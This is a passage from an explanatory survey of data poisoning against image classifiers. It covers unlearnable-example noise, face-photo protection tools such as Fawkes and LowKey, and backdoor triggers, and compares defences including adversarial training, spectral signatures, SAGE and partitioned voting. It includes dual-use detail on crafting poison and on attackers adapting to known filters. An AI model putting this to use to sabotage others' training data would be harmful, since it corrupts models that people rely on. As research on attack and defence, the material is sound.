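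A ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 13.54% accuracy on clean test images, lower than with error-minimising noise in the same comparison. Making the patterns for CIFAR-10 took less than 3 seconds, while the two optimised methods took about an hour each. Patterns that varied independently from pixel to pixel, rather than in coarse blocks, had little effect once the victim used random crops and flips.

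This shows that a simple shortcut is enough to ruin training, but not that every attack works only through shortcuts. The random patterns contain no features of cats or dogs, so the network learns little that it can use on a clean test image, and its accuracy stays near chance. Adversarial perturbations do contain such features, which is why they can push accuracy below chance and why relabelling turns them into useful training data. The shortcut and feature explanations are compatible, because perturbations with features of a fixed wrong class are simple enough to serve as a shortcut. Ordinary images then activate that shortcut for the wrong class.

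*How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It accepts that the perturbations of Fowl and colleagues are an effective availability attack, but argues that they do not make data unlearnable, because they mislead the network instead of leaving it with nothing to learn. Other work on error-minimising noise, such as *To See is Not to Learn* (2026), treats the shortcut as the core of the method. The question is still open, and *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) offers an explanation based on mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

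Comparing the strength of these methods requires caution. For TensorClog, an earlier attack, Fowl and colleagues report a victim accuracy of 84% on CIFAR-10, while Yu, Zhang and colleagues report 48%. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* notes that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate such attacks.

### Protecting pictures from scraping

Much of this research presents the attack as protection. The "attacker" is a person or company that publishes images, and the "victim" is a developer who collects them without permission. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) describes the aim as limiting what models can learn from released images while keeping the images useful to people. Fowl and colleagues have in mind social media companies, which would also protect the advantage they get from having the data.

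Face recognition is the main test case. Huang and colleagues perturbed the pictures of 50 people in WebFace, a dataset of 10,575 people, and trained a network to name the person in a photograph. It recognised clean pictures of the 50 protected people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. Fowl and colleagues used class-targeted perturbations and reduced accuracy on the protected people to 8%. Yu, Zhang and colleagues used random patterns, which can be prepared without any other face pictures, and accuracy on the protected people was 13.6%.

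These figures apply to a classifier that learns the protected people as separate classes. Many recognition systems instead convert each photograph into a list of numbers and compare the lists. When Huang and colleagues tested their network on judging whether two clean photographs showed the same person, it still performed well on the protected people, though less well than on others. It had learned how to compare faces in general from the photographs of thousands of unprotected people. The protection held in this test only when every picture in the training set had the noise.

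A developer might also detect the perturbed pictures and delete them. *Data Leverage* (2020), which examines how the public can put pressure on technology companies, points out that poisoning then amounts to withholding data. That is a good outcome for somebody who only wants to stay out of a training set, but less good for somebody who wants to damage the model or whose unperturbed pictures are also online.

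### The developer moves last

The most serious objection, made in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021), is that a user has to choose a perturbation before publishing a picture and can't change it once somebody has copied the picture. The developer can choose a training method afterwards, even years later. The perturbation must therefore work against every future model, while each future model has to resist only perturbations that already exist.

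Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that there can be no arms race here of the kind security researchers often expect, in which better attacks answer better defences. Once a model resists last year's perturbations, its developer can train it on last year's pictures and ignore newer ones. Faces change slowly enough for this to work, since a system trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognise that person at 30.

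They tested two tools that perturb pictures of faces. Fawkes had more than 500,000 downloads, and LowKey was available through a website. In each trial, one celebrity from a set of 530 perturbed all of their own training pictures, and the developer compared new, clean photographs with the collected ones. They repeated this for 20 people.

The first version of Fawkes, released in July 2020, substantially raised the error rate only for the model it was designed against. A version from April 2021 raised the error rate to 100% for the model it was designed against and worked against several other established models. But it failed against MagFace, a method published in March 2021, and against a face recogniser that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built from CLIP, a general image model OpenAI released in January 2021. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against the CLIP-based recogniser.

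Updating the tool did not help people who had used the old version. When half of a person's pictures had the 2020 perturbation and half had the 2021 one, the error rate of the model that the newer version targeted fell from 100% to 6%. One unperturbed picture among many perturbed ones also greatly reduced the protection, and most people already have unperturbed pictures online.

Their experiments may make recognition easier than it is in practice, because they used curated pictures of celebrities, with only one person protecting himself at a time. On the other hand, they counted only the system's first guess, while the police might be satisfied with a list of 50 candidates. They built the CLIP model themselves, and it is not a product in use. They acknowledge that somebody could design a perturbation against it, but this does not affect their argument, because the perturbation would come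 too late for pictures already collected. They conclude that privacy needs legislation, and warn that the tools may lead cautious people to publish pictures they would otherwise have kept private.

The tests of Fawkes and LowKey differ from the setting for error-minimising noise because the developer compared faces with a ready-made network instead of training one from scratch. The argument about timing applies to both, but the measured failures do not necessarily carry over from one to the other.

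### Newer evidence on pretrained models

*When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on error-minimising noise and related methods. Most earlier tests used victims that started from random parameters, but developers often start from a network pretrained on another dataset and continue training it on their own images. Li and colleagues trained all layers of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on perturbed CIFAR-10 images, with an l_∞ bound of 8/255 for their own noise. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

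| Type of noise | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Robust error-minimising | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| Linearly separable patterns | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| Game unlearnable examples | 13.25% | 23.17% |
| New noise by Li and colleagues | 10.18% | 14.40% |

The noise offered almost no protection, since the pretrained network reached 82.72% with it and 84.10% on clean training images. The robust version comes from *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022), which redesigned error-minimising noise to work against adversarial training. This version did worse here than the original noise, so protection against one training method may not help against another.

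Shortcuts explain this weakness well. A network that starts from random parameters learns the noise more easily than the content of the pictures. A pretrained network already recognises fur, wheels and wings, so it can easily use the content too. When Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers with random ones step by step, the noise gradually became effective again. This is better evidence than the two columns of the table, which may come from different training procedures, since all four figures they give for error-minimising noise on networks trained from scratch match those Huang and colleagues published in 2021.

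The comparison did not include the perturbations of Fowl and colleagues, which contain features of real classes. A pretrained network may already respond to those features, so these perturbations could work better or worse than random-looking patterns.

*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) also finds that protection weakens when developers load the early layers of a pretrained network and keep them fixed. It proposes a new kind of noise to restore the protection, as Li and colleagues do. Such noise may better protect pictures that nobody has published yet. Li and colleagues' version still held accuracy to about 21% when the victim's network had been trained on CIFAR-100 instead of ImageNet. The new noise cannot help people who have already shared pictures with the older noise, an asymmetry that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues described.

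*The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel* (2026) suggests that large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, may resist existing protective noise because of their size and extensive training.

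## Which defences work?

The best defence depends on how much of the training data the attacker has altered. If the attacker has perturbed nearly every image, removing the altered ones would leave almost nothing to train on, so the developer needs a training method that works despite the perturbations. If the attacker has planted a backdoor with a few hundred images, the developer can discard suspicious images and still have enough data, but has to find them first.

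The two cases also differ in how easily the developer can check the result. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) point out that a developer can measure a loss of overall accuracy and adjust the training to reduce it. With a backdoor, a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily tell whether a defence has worked.

### Adversarial training on a fully perturbed dataset

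Adversarial training suits norm-bounded poisoning because, if the attacker moved an image by at most ε, the clean original lies within ε of the poisoned copy. A developer who trains the model to give the right label everywhere in the l_p ball of radius ε around the poisoned copy therefore also trains it to label the original correctly, without knowing where the original is.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, state this as a bound. Let x be a clean image with label y, and let x̂ be its poisoned copy, with ‖x̂ − x‖_p ≤ ε. For any parameters θ,

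L(x, y, θ) ≤ the maximum of L(x', y, θ) over ‖x' − x̂‖_p ≤ ε

The inequality holds because the maximum is taken over a set of images that includes x. Averaged over the data, the left side is the loss on clean images and the right side is the quantity that adversarial training minimises. The result holds for any classifier and any measure of distance, provided the attacker does not change the labels.

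The bird from the earlier linear example shows the difference from ordinary training. The original was (0, −1, 0), and the l_2-perturbed copy was (−0.6, −0.2, 0), which is a distance of 1 from it. Suppose the model has weights (−3, 1, 0).

| Image | Margin for "bird" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned copy | 1.6 | 0.18 |
| Clean original | −1 | 1.31 |
| Worst image within l_2 distance 1 of the poisoned copy | −1.56 | 1.75 |

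Ordinary training minimises the loss of 0.18, so it hardly changes these weights, even though they misclassify the original. Adversarial training minimises the loss of 1.75, and reducing that loss far enough must also reduce the loss on the original.

The bound helps only if adversarial training achieves a low worst-case loss, and the model must still generalise to new images. The bound also depends on the radius the developer chooses. If that radius is smaller than the attacker's, the bound is no longer guaranteed, because the clean image may lie outside the ball. A larger radius preserves the guarantee, but the bound may then be far above the true loss.

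### How the features change

Tao and colleagues also analysed a simple model with one robust feature and many fragile ones. Suppose that on clean images the robust feature averages 1 in the direction of the correct label, each fragile feature averages 0.1, and the l_∞ bound is 0.2. The attacker can raise the loss by shifting the fragile features to −0.1, which makes them misleading, or lower it by shifting them to 0.3, which makes them look more useful than they are.

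Adversarial training prepares the classifier for a further shift of 0.2 in the worst direction. If the fragile features have a poisoned average of −0.1, that shift can reverse its sign, so the best robust linear classifier ignores them. If the average is 0.3, the shift reduces it to 0.1, and the classifier still uses the features, but less. The robust feature remains useful in both cases because it falls only from 1 to 0.8.

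### Results and costs

Fowl and colleagues tested seven defences on CIFAR-10 images with class-targeted perturbations within an l_∞ bound of 8/255. The victim model was a ResNet-18.

| Training method | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, perturbed images | 7.25% |
| Random noise | 6.55% |
| Cutout (remove part of each image) | 8.11% |
| CutMix (replace part with a piece of another image) | 10.09% |
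| Gaussian smoothing | 11.94% |
| Mixup (blend pairs of images and their labels) | 15.86% |
| Differentially private training | 24.61% |
| Adversarial training | 83.01% |
| Ordinary training, clean images | 94.56% |

Differentially private training limits the size of each image's gradient and adds noise, so no single image has much influence. This offers limited protection when every image is poisoned, because many small influences can add up.

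In a similar test, Tao and colleagues raised accuracy from 15.70% to 84.18% with adversarial training. The same method reached 85.18% on clean images, compared with 94.62% for ordinary training. The defence therefore caused most of the remaining drop in accuracy, and the poison only about one percentage point. A variant of adversarial training that starts with weaker perturbations reached 86.05% on the poisoned images.

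Adversarial training can reduce accuracy much more on other data. Fowl and colleagues cite a fall from 76.13% to 47.91% for a ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet, and expect a larger fall on poisoned data. The method also takes longer, because the developer has to compute new perturbations throughout training. In a test by Geiping and colleagues in which the victim retrained only the last layer, adversarial training increased the running time from 8 minutes to 42.

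A small trusted dataset may be a better defence. In the earlier experiments by Fowl and colleagues, ordinary training on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images gave almost the same accuracy as adversarial training on 50,000 perturbed ones. Tao and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches, since extra clean images also improved adversarial training in their tests on photographed house numbers.

### Choosing the radius

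A developer rarely knows the attacker's bound. Tao and colleagues varied the radius of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 images with l_2 perturbations of up to about 128 on the 0 to 255 scale. The best radius was about 64 for perturbations computed separately for each image and 102 for perturbations shared by a class. A radius of about 26 was enough to greatly reduce the effect of random class patterns.

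All these values are below the attacker's bound, where the theorem gives no guarantee. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) also reports that adversarial training works at radii smaller than the attacker's. As the radius grew, the poisons gradually lost their effect, but a large radius reduced accuracy even on clean data. A developer with a small clean test set could therefore start with a small radius and increase it only while accuracy improves.

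### Compression and purification

Processing each image once before training, to remove the perturbation while keeping the content, would take less computation. JPEG compression is an obvious candidate because it discards fine detail. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that compression often reversed small perturbations against trained classifiers, but not larger ones.

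*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) examined how compression affects images poisoned to disrupt an image generator. The changes in pixel values clustered around two values before compression, but after strong compression they had a single peak and resembled random noise. If the same happened to poison for classifiers, compression could help a great deal, since small random noise does little harm to training.

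But neither experiment trained a classifier on compressed poison. Gaussian smoothing, which also removes fine detail, recovered very little accuracy in tests by Fowl and colleagues. Compression may do even less against patterns made of coarse blocks, which have less fine detail to remove.

Purification uses a generative model to rebuild each image. In a common version, the developer adds noise to the image, then a model trained on clean pictures removes it. The noise should drown out the perturbation, and the model should restore only what ordinary pictures contain. Too little noise may leave the perturbation in place, while too much destroys the details that identify the class. A generative model may also copy images imperfectly, as the GAN used by Turner and colleagues did. The developer also needs clean data to train the purifier, or has to trust somebody else's.

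Purification doesn't require finding the poisoned images, so developers can use it on a fully perturbed dataset or on one with a backdoor. They can also use it to remove triggers from inputs once the model is in use, though Abbasi and colleagues note that defences at this stage add delay and can raise false alarms.

### Why adversarial training can miss a visible trigger

When an attacker perturbs the whole dataset, the attack consists only of changes within the norm bound. A backdoor attack also uses a trigger, which can exceed that bound. For example, a black-and-white square placed over a pixel of value 120 changes it by 120 or 135 levels, far more than an l_∞ bound of 8 allows. A model can therefore resist every change within the bound and still respond to the square.

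Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, tested adversarial training as a defence on CIFAR-10. They put a three-by-three checkerboard on 250 correctly labelled images of one class. With an l_∞ bound of 12/255, the attack success rate was still 100%, and clean accuracy fell to about 80%. At 16/255 the attack failed, but clean accuracy was only about 70%.

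The backdoor grew stronger as the bound increased, up to 12/255. Based on the two-feature model, this may be because adversarial training repeatedly perturbs the poisoned images to make them hard to classify but cannot erase the square. This resembles the attacker's method in the label-consistent attack and increases the push on the trigger weight. Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

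Adversarial training can stop some backdoors. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), it reduced the attack success rate from 100% to at most 5%.

Gao and colleagues had more success with spatial adversarial training, which moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. This distorts the square, so the model learns not to depend on its exact form. The attack success rate fell to 3%, with 84% clean accuracy. With random movements, the attack succeeded 45% of the time at about the same clean accuracy, so searching for the worst movement mattered.

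Spatial training worked poorly against a faint pattern blended into the whole image, which ordinary l_∞ adversarial training could stop. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the two in composite adversarial training, and compared it with four other defences:

- Fine-pruning removes units that are inactive on clean images, since these may respond only to the trigger.
- Neural attention distillation trains the backdoored network to imitate a copy that the developer has retrained on clean images.
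- Anti-backdoor learning picks out suspicious images by their loss early in training, then trains the network to forget them.
- Differentially private training limits the influence of each image, as described above.

The table shows their results against the label-consistent attack itself, with the trigger in all four corners of the image. They poisoned 500 images in CIFAR-10, a tenth of the target class, and 250 in CIFAR-100, half of the target class.

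| Defence | Needs clean images | CIFAR-10: attack success rate | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: attack success rate | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 88.6% | 94.5% | 98.7% | 75.9% |
| Fine-pruning | Yes | 0.0% | 85.5% | 0.0% | 59.4% |
| Neural attention distillation | Yes | 0.1% | 79.8% | 0.2% | 60.8% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | No | 0.0% | 83.4% | 86.0% | 67.8% |
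| Differentially private training | No | 99.4% | 71.2% | 95.9% | 23.8% |
| Composite adversarial training | No | 0.2% | 82.2% | 0.0% | 56.7% |

Several defences stopped the attack, but each lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at least nine percentage points. A developer who only suspects a backdoor may be unwilling to accept that loss. Differentially private training failed on both datasets, perhaps because the network learned the same trigger from hundreds of images, so limiting each image's influence was not enough.

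Success against one attack did not reliably predict success against others. Fine-pruning stopped the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10, but five of the other six attacks still had success rates above 90%. Composite adversarial training kept the success rates of all seven below 6%. Neural attention distillation allowed an average success rate of 8% but kept clean accuracy higher, at an average of 88% compared with 82%, so it may suit a developer who has clean images.

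### Training against simulated poison

Geiping and colleagues adapted adversarial training to attacks that alter a small part of the data. Instead of making test images hard to classify, the developer simulates a poisoning attack during training:

1. Split each batch of images at random into a "poison" part and a "target" part.
2. Perturb the poison part so that training on it would make the current model misclassify the targets. Geiping and colleagues used five steps of gradient matching.
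3. Train on both parts with their original labels.

The developer needs no clean data and does not have to find the real poison, but must choose a perturbation bound and an attack to simulate.

The defence reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to 0% on a network trained from scratch, and that of MetaPoison from 70% to 10%. It reduced the success rate of the *Poison Frogs* attack on a network with only the last layer retrained from 100% to 15%, or to 0% when the developer simulated gradient matching instead. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of around 10%.

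These attacks stay within an l_∞ bound. For visible triggers, Geiping and colleagues instead added a four-by-four patch, either a noisy checkerboard or a small logo, to 5% of CIFAR-10's training images, all from the target class.

| Defence | Success rate: checkerboard | Success rate: logo | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 80% | 92% |
| Spectral signatures | 69% | 84% | 77% |
| Differentially private training | 50% | 94% | 69% |
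| Paste random noise patches | 30% | 66% | 92% |
| Paste pieces of other training images | 26% | 26% | 91% |

CutMix, which pastes pieces of other images into training images, took no extra time and lowered clean accuracy by only about half a percentage point. That makes it an attractive precaution, even though about a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. But it was almost useless on the fully perturbed dataset. A piece cut from a picture with a trigger may show the bird without the trigger, but every piece of a fully perturbed picture contains some of the perturbation.

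Pasting noise helped much less against the logo than against the checkerboard, so protection against one kind of patch may not extend to others. Searching for the worst possible patch took six hours and hardly reduced either success rate, probably because the search is difficult.

### Spectral signatures

Filtering means trying to remove the poisoned images and training on the rest. Spectral signatures, one of the best-known filters, relies on poisoned images being a minority of their class and differing consistently from clean ones in a trained network's internal representations.

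The developer first trains a network on the suspect data and records its internal features for each image. For each class, he subtracts the average features and finds the direction v in which the images vary most. Each image then receives the score

((f(x) − average) · v)²

He removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network.

Suppose a class has eight clean images of birds and two poisoned ones, and the network computes two features. The first is +1 for four of the clean images, −1 for the other four and 0 for the poisoned ones. The second is 0 for the clean images and 5 for the poisoned ones, so its average is 1. The clean images lie 1 below that average and the poisoned images 4 above it. The images vary most along the second feature, so each image's score is its squared distance from that average, which is 1 for the clean images and 16 for the poisoned ones.

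If the second feature is only 1.5 for poisoned birds, the largest variation is in the first feature, where clean birds have a score of 1 and poisoned birds have a score of 0. The filter would then remove clean birds and keep the poisoned ones.

The published results vary just as much. When Geiping and colleagues tested a version of feature collision on a network with only its last layer retrained, spectral signatures reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 0% without lowering clean accuracy. This case favoured the defence because the attack gathers many poisoned images around one point in feature space. Against the visible patches in the table, the same defence failed and lowered clean accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

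That test was hard for the filters because the attacker had poisoned half the target class, so the poison was no longer a small minority. But Geiping and colleagues also helped the filters by giving them the exact number of poisoned images, which a developer would not know.

### Filtering with 22 verified images

A filter may work better if a few poisoned images are already known. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) starts with two verified clean images from each CIFAR-10 class and two verified poisoned images, then compares every other training image with these 22.

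To do so, they train a network on CIFAR-100 so that similar images have similar features, then keep it fixed. For each new image, they measure its similarity s_j to verified image j, and set g_j to 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The estimated probability of poison is

Σ e^(τ × s_j) × g_j / Σ e^(τ × s_j)

Here τ sets how much more weight the closest images receive. If the estimate is at least 0.5, SAGE removes the image.

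Suppose τ is 10 and a new image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.5 to all 20 clean ones. The estimate is 0.85, so SAGE removes the image. If its similarity to the poisoned examples were 0.7, the estimate would be 0.42 and the image would remain. SAGE fits no parameters to the verified set, so it avoids the overfitting you would expect from a classifier trained on 22 images.

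Han and colleagues tested the SAGE defence on CIFAR-10 against three attacks that need no trigger, including feature collision and gradient matching. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average, removed less than 2% of the dataset and kept the attacks' success rate to at most 5%. Without a defence, gradient matching succeeded in 75% to 100% of trials.

Clean accuracy fell by about five percentage points in the tests on gradient matching. Removing a few hundred images is unlikely to explain this drop. Accuracy fell just as much with another filter that removed only about 200, so the defended networks may have been trained differently.

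Clean-label backdoors were harder to remove. The next table gives attack success rates when the attacker poisoned 500 images, a tenth of the target class. Narcissus optimises its trigger, while the *Wicked Oddities* attacks add a fixed trigger to images that are naturally hard to classify. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures by rescaling the features, so ordinary variation among clean images is less likely to hide the poison. FLARE looks for unusual activity in all layers of the network.

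| Attack | No defence | SAGE | SPECTRE | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 12% | 5% |
| *Wicked Oddities*, patch | 90% | 27% | 90% | 7% |
| *Wicked Oddities*, blended | 94% | 46% | 56% | 10% |
| *Wicked Oddities*, wave pattern | 94% | 34% | 76% | 7% |

Attacks succeeded least often against FLARE, but it left networks with only 46% to 55% clean accuracy, compared with 93% to 95% for SAGE. SAGE therefore offers the best compromise on the three *Wicked Oddities* attacks, although the backdoors still worked a quarter to almost half of the time, which is a serious problem. Han and colleagues did not test the label-consistent attack.

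Training the feature network takes only about 30 minutes, and checking 50,000 images takes four minutes. The main difficulty is first finding two poisoned images, since professional inspectors in an earlier study missed over 86% of poisoned images with correct labels. SAGE would suit a developer who has already found part of an attack better than one who only wants to know whether an attack exists.

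How the clean images are chosen also matters. When Han and colleagues chose the same number from each class, SAGE removed about 180 to 220 clean images in one set of tests, compared with 1,500 to 2,200 when they chose at random. They also warn that a feature network trained on everyday photographs may work less well on other data, such as medical images.

### Guarantees from a vote

The evidence for all these defences comes from experiments with particular attacks. Partitioning, by contrast, can give a guarantee that covers any change to a limited number of images. As Geiping and colleagues describe it, the developer splits the data into separate groups, trains a model on each and classifies new images by the models' majority vote.

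Suppose a developer splits 50,000 images into 250 groups of 200 and trains one model on each group. For one test image, 150 models vote "truck", 50 vote "bird" and the rest vote for other classes. Altering a training image affects only one model, and therefore at most one vote, as long as the alteration does not move any images between groups. Changing a vote from "truck" to "bird" reduces the lead of 100 by two, so the attacker needs to alter at least 50 images to produce a tie. With 49 or fewer, the prediction cannot change, whether the attacker uses faint perturbations, visible squares or wrong labels.

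The drawback is that each model trains on very little data. Turner and colleagues needed about 300 poisoned images in their most realistic test, but even a unanimous vote of 250 models guarantees a prediction against at most 124. A guarantee against 300 would need at least 601 models, each trained on about 83 CIFAR-10 images, which would probably make them poor classifiers.

An attack may fail even without a guarantee against it, since one or two poisoned images in each group might be too few to plant a backdoor. But if the attacker has perturbed the whole dataset, every model trains on poisoned data and the vote offers no protection in principle.

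### Attackers who know the defence

Attack papers, including *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021), *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) and *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025), report attacks that resist many defences. A developer should therefore ask how a defence performs against an attacker who knows about it.

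Testing a defence against an attacker who doesn't know about it can be misleading, because almost any unexpected change in training makes poison less effective. A different learning rate or extra data augmentation may be enough to weaken it, as Geiping and colleagues point out. A new defence can therefore appear to work just because the attacker prepared for a different training procedure. So Geiping and colleagues let the attacker craft the poison using a model trained with their own defence and the same settings, wherever the attack allowed it.

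An attacker can add any score that a filter uses to recognise unusual images to his own objective, and search for poison that scores low. Keeping the choice of filter secret is weak protection if the developer uses a published one. The developer is better placed when somebody has perturbed a whole dataset before publishing it, because the developer can then choose a defence after the perturbations are fixed.

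When an attacker who knows the defence fails, that is only limited evidence that the defence works. Gao and colleagues designed an attack specifically against l_∞ adversarial training, and it succeeded less than 3% of the time. They suspect that the optimisation was too difficult to solve well, so a better method might succeed. In their earlier tests, a plain checkerboard on correctly labelled images had already defeated adversarial training with a larger bound.

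Han and colleagues have not yet tested SAGE against attackers who plan for it. They think its most likely weakness is its main assumption, that poisoned images resemble one another. The attack success rates in their tables therefore apply to attackers who did not plan for SAGE, and could be higher for those who did.
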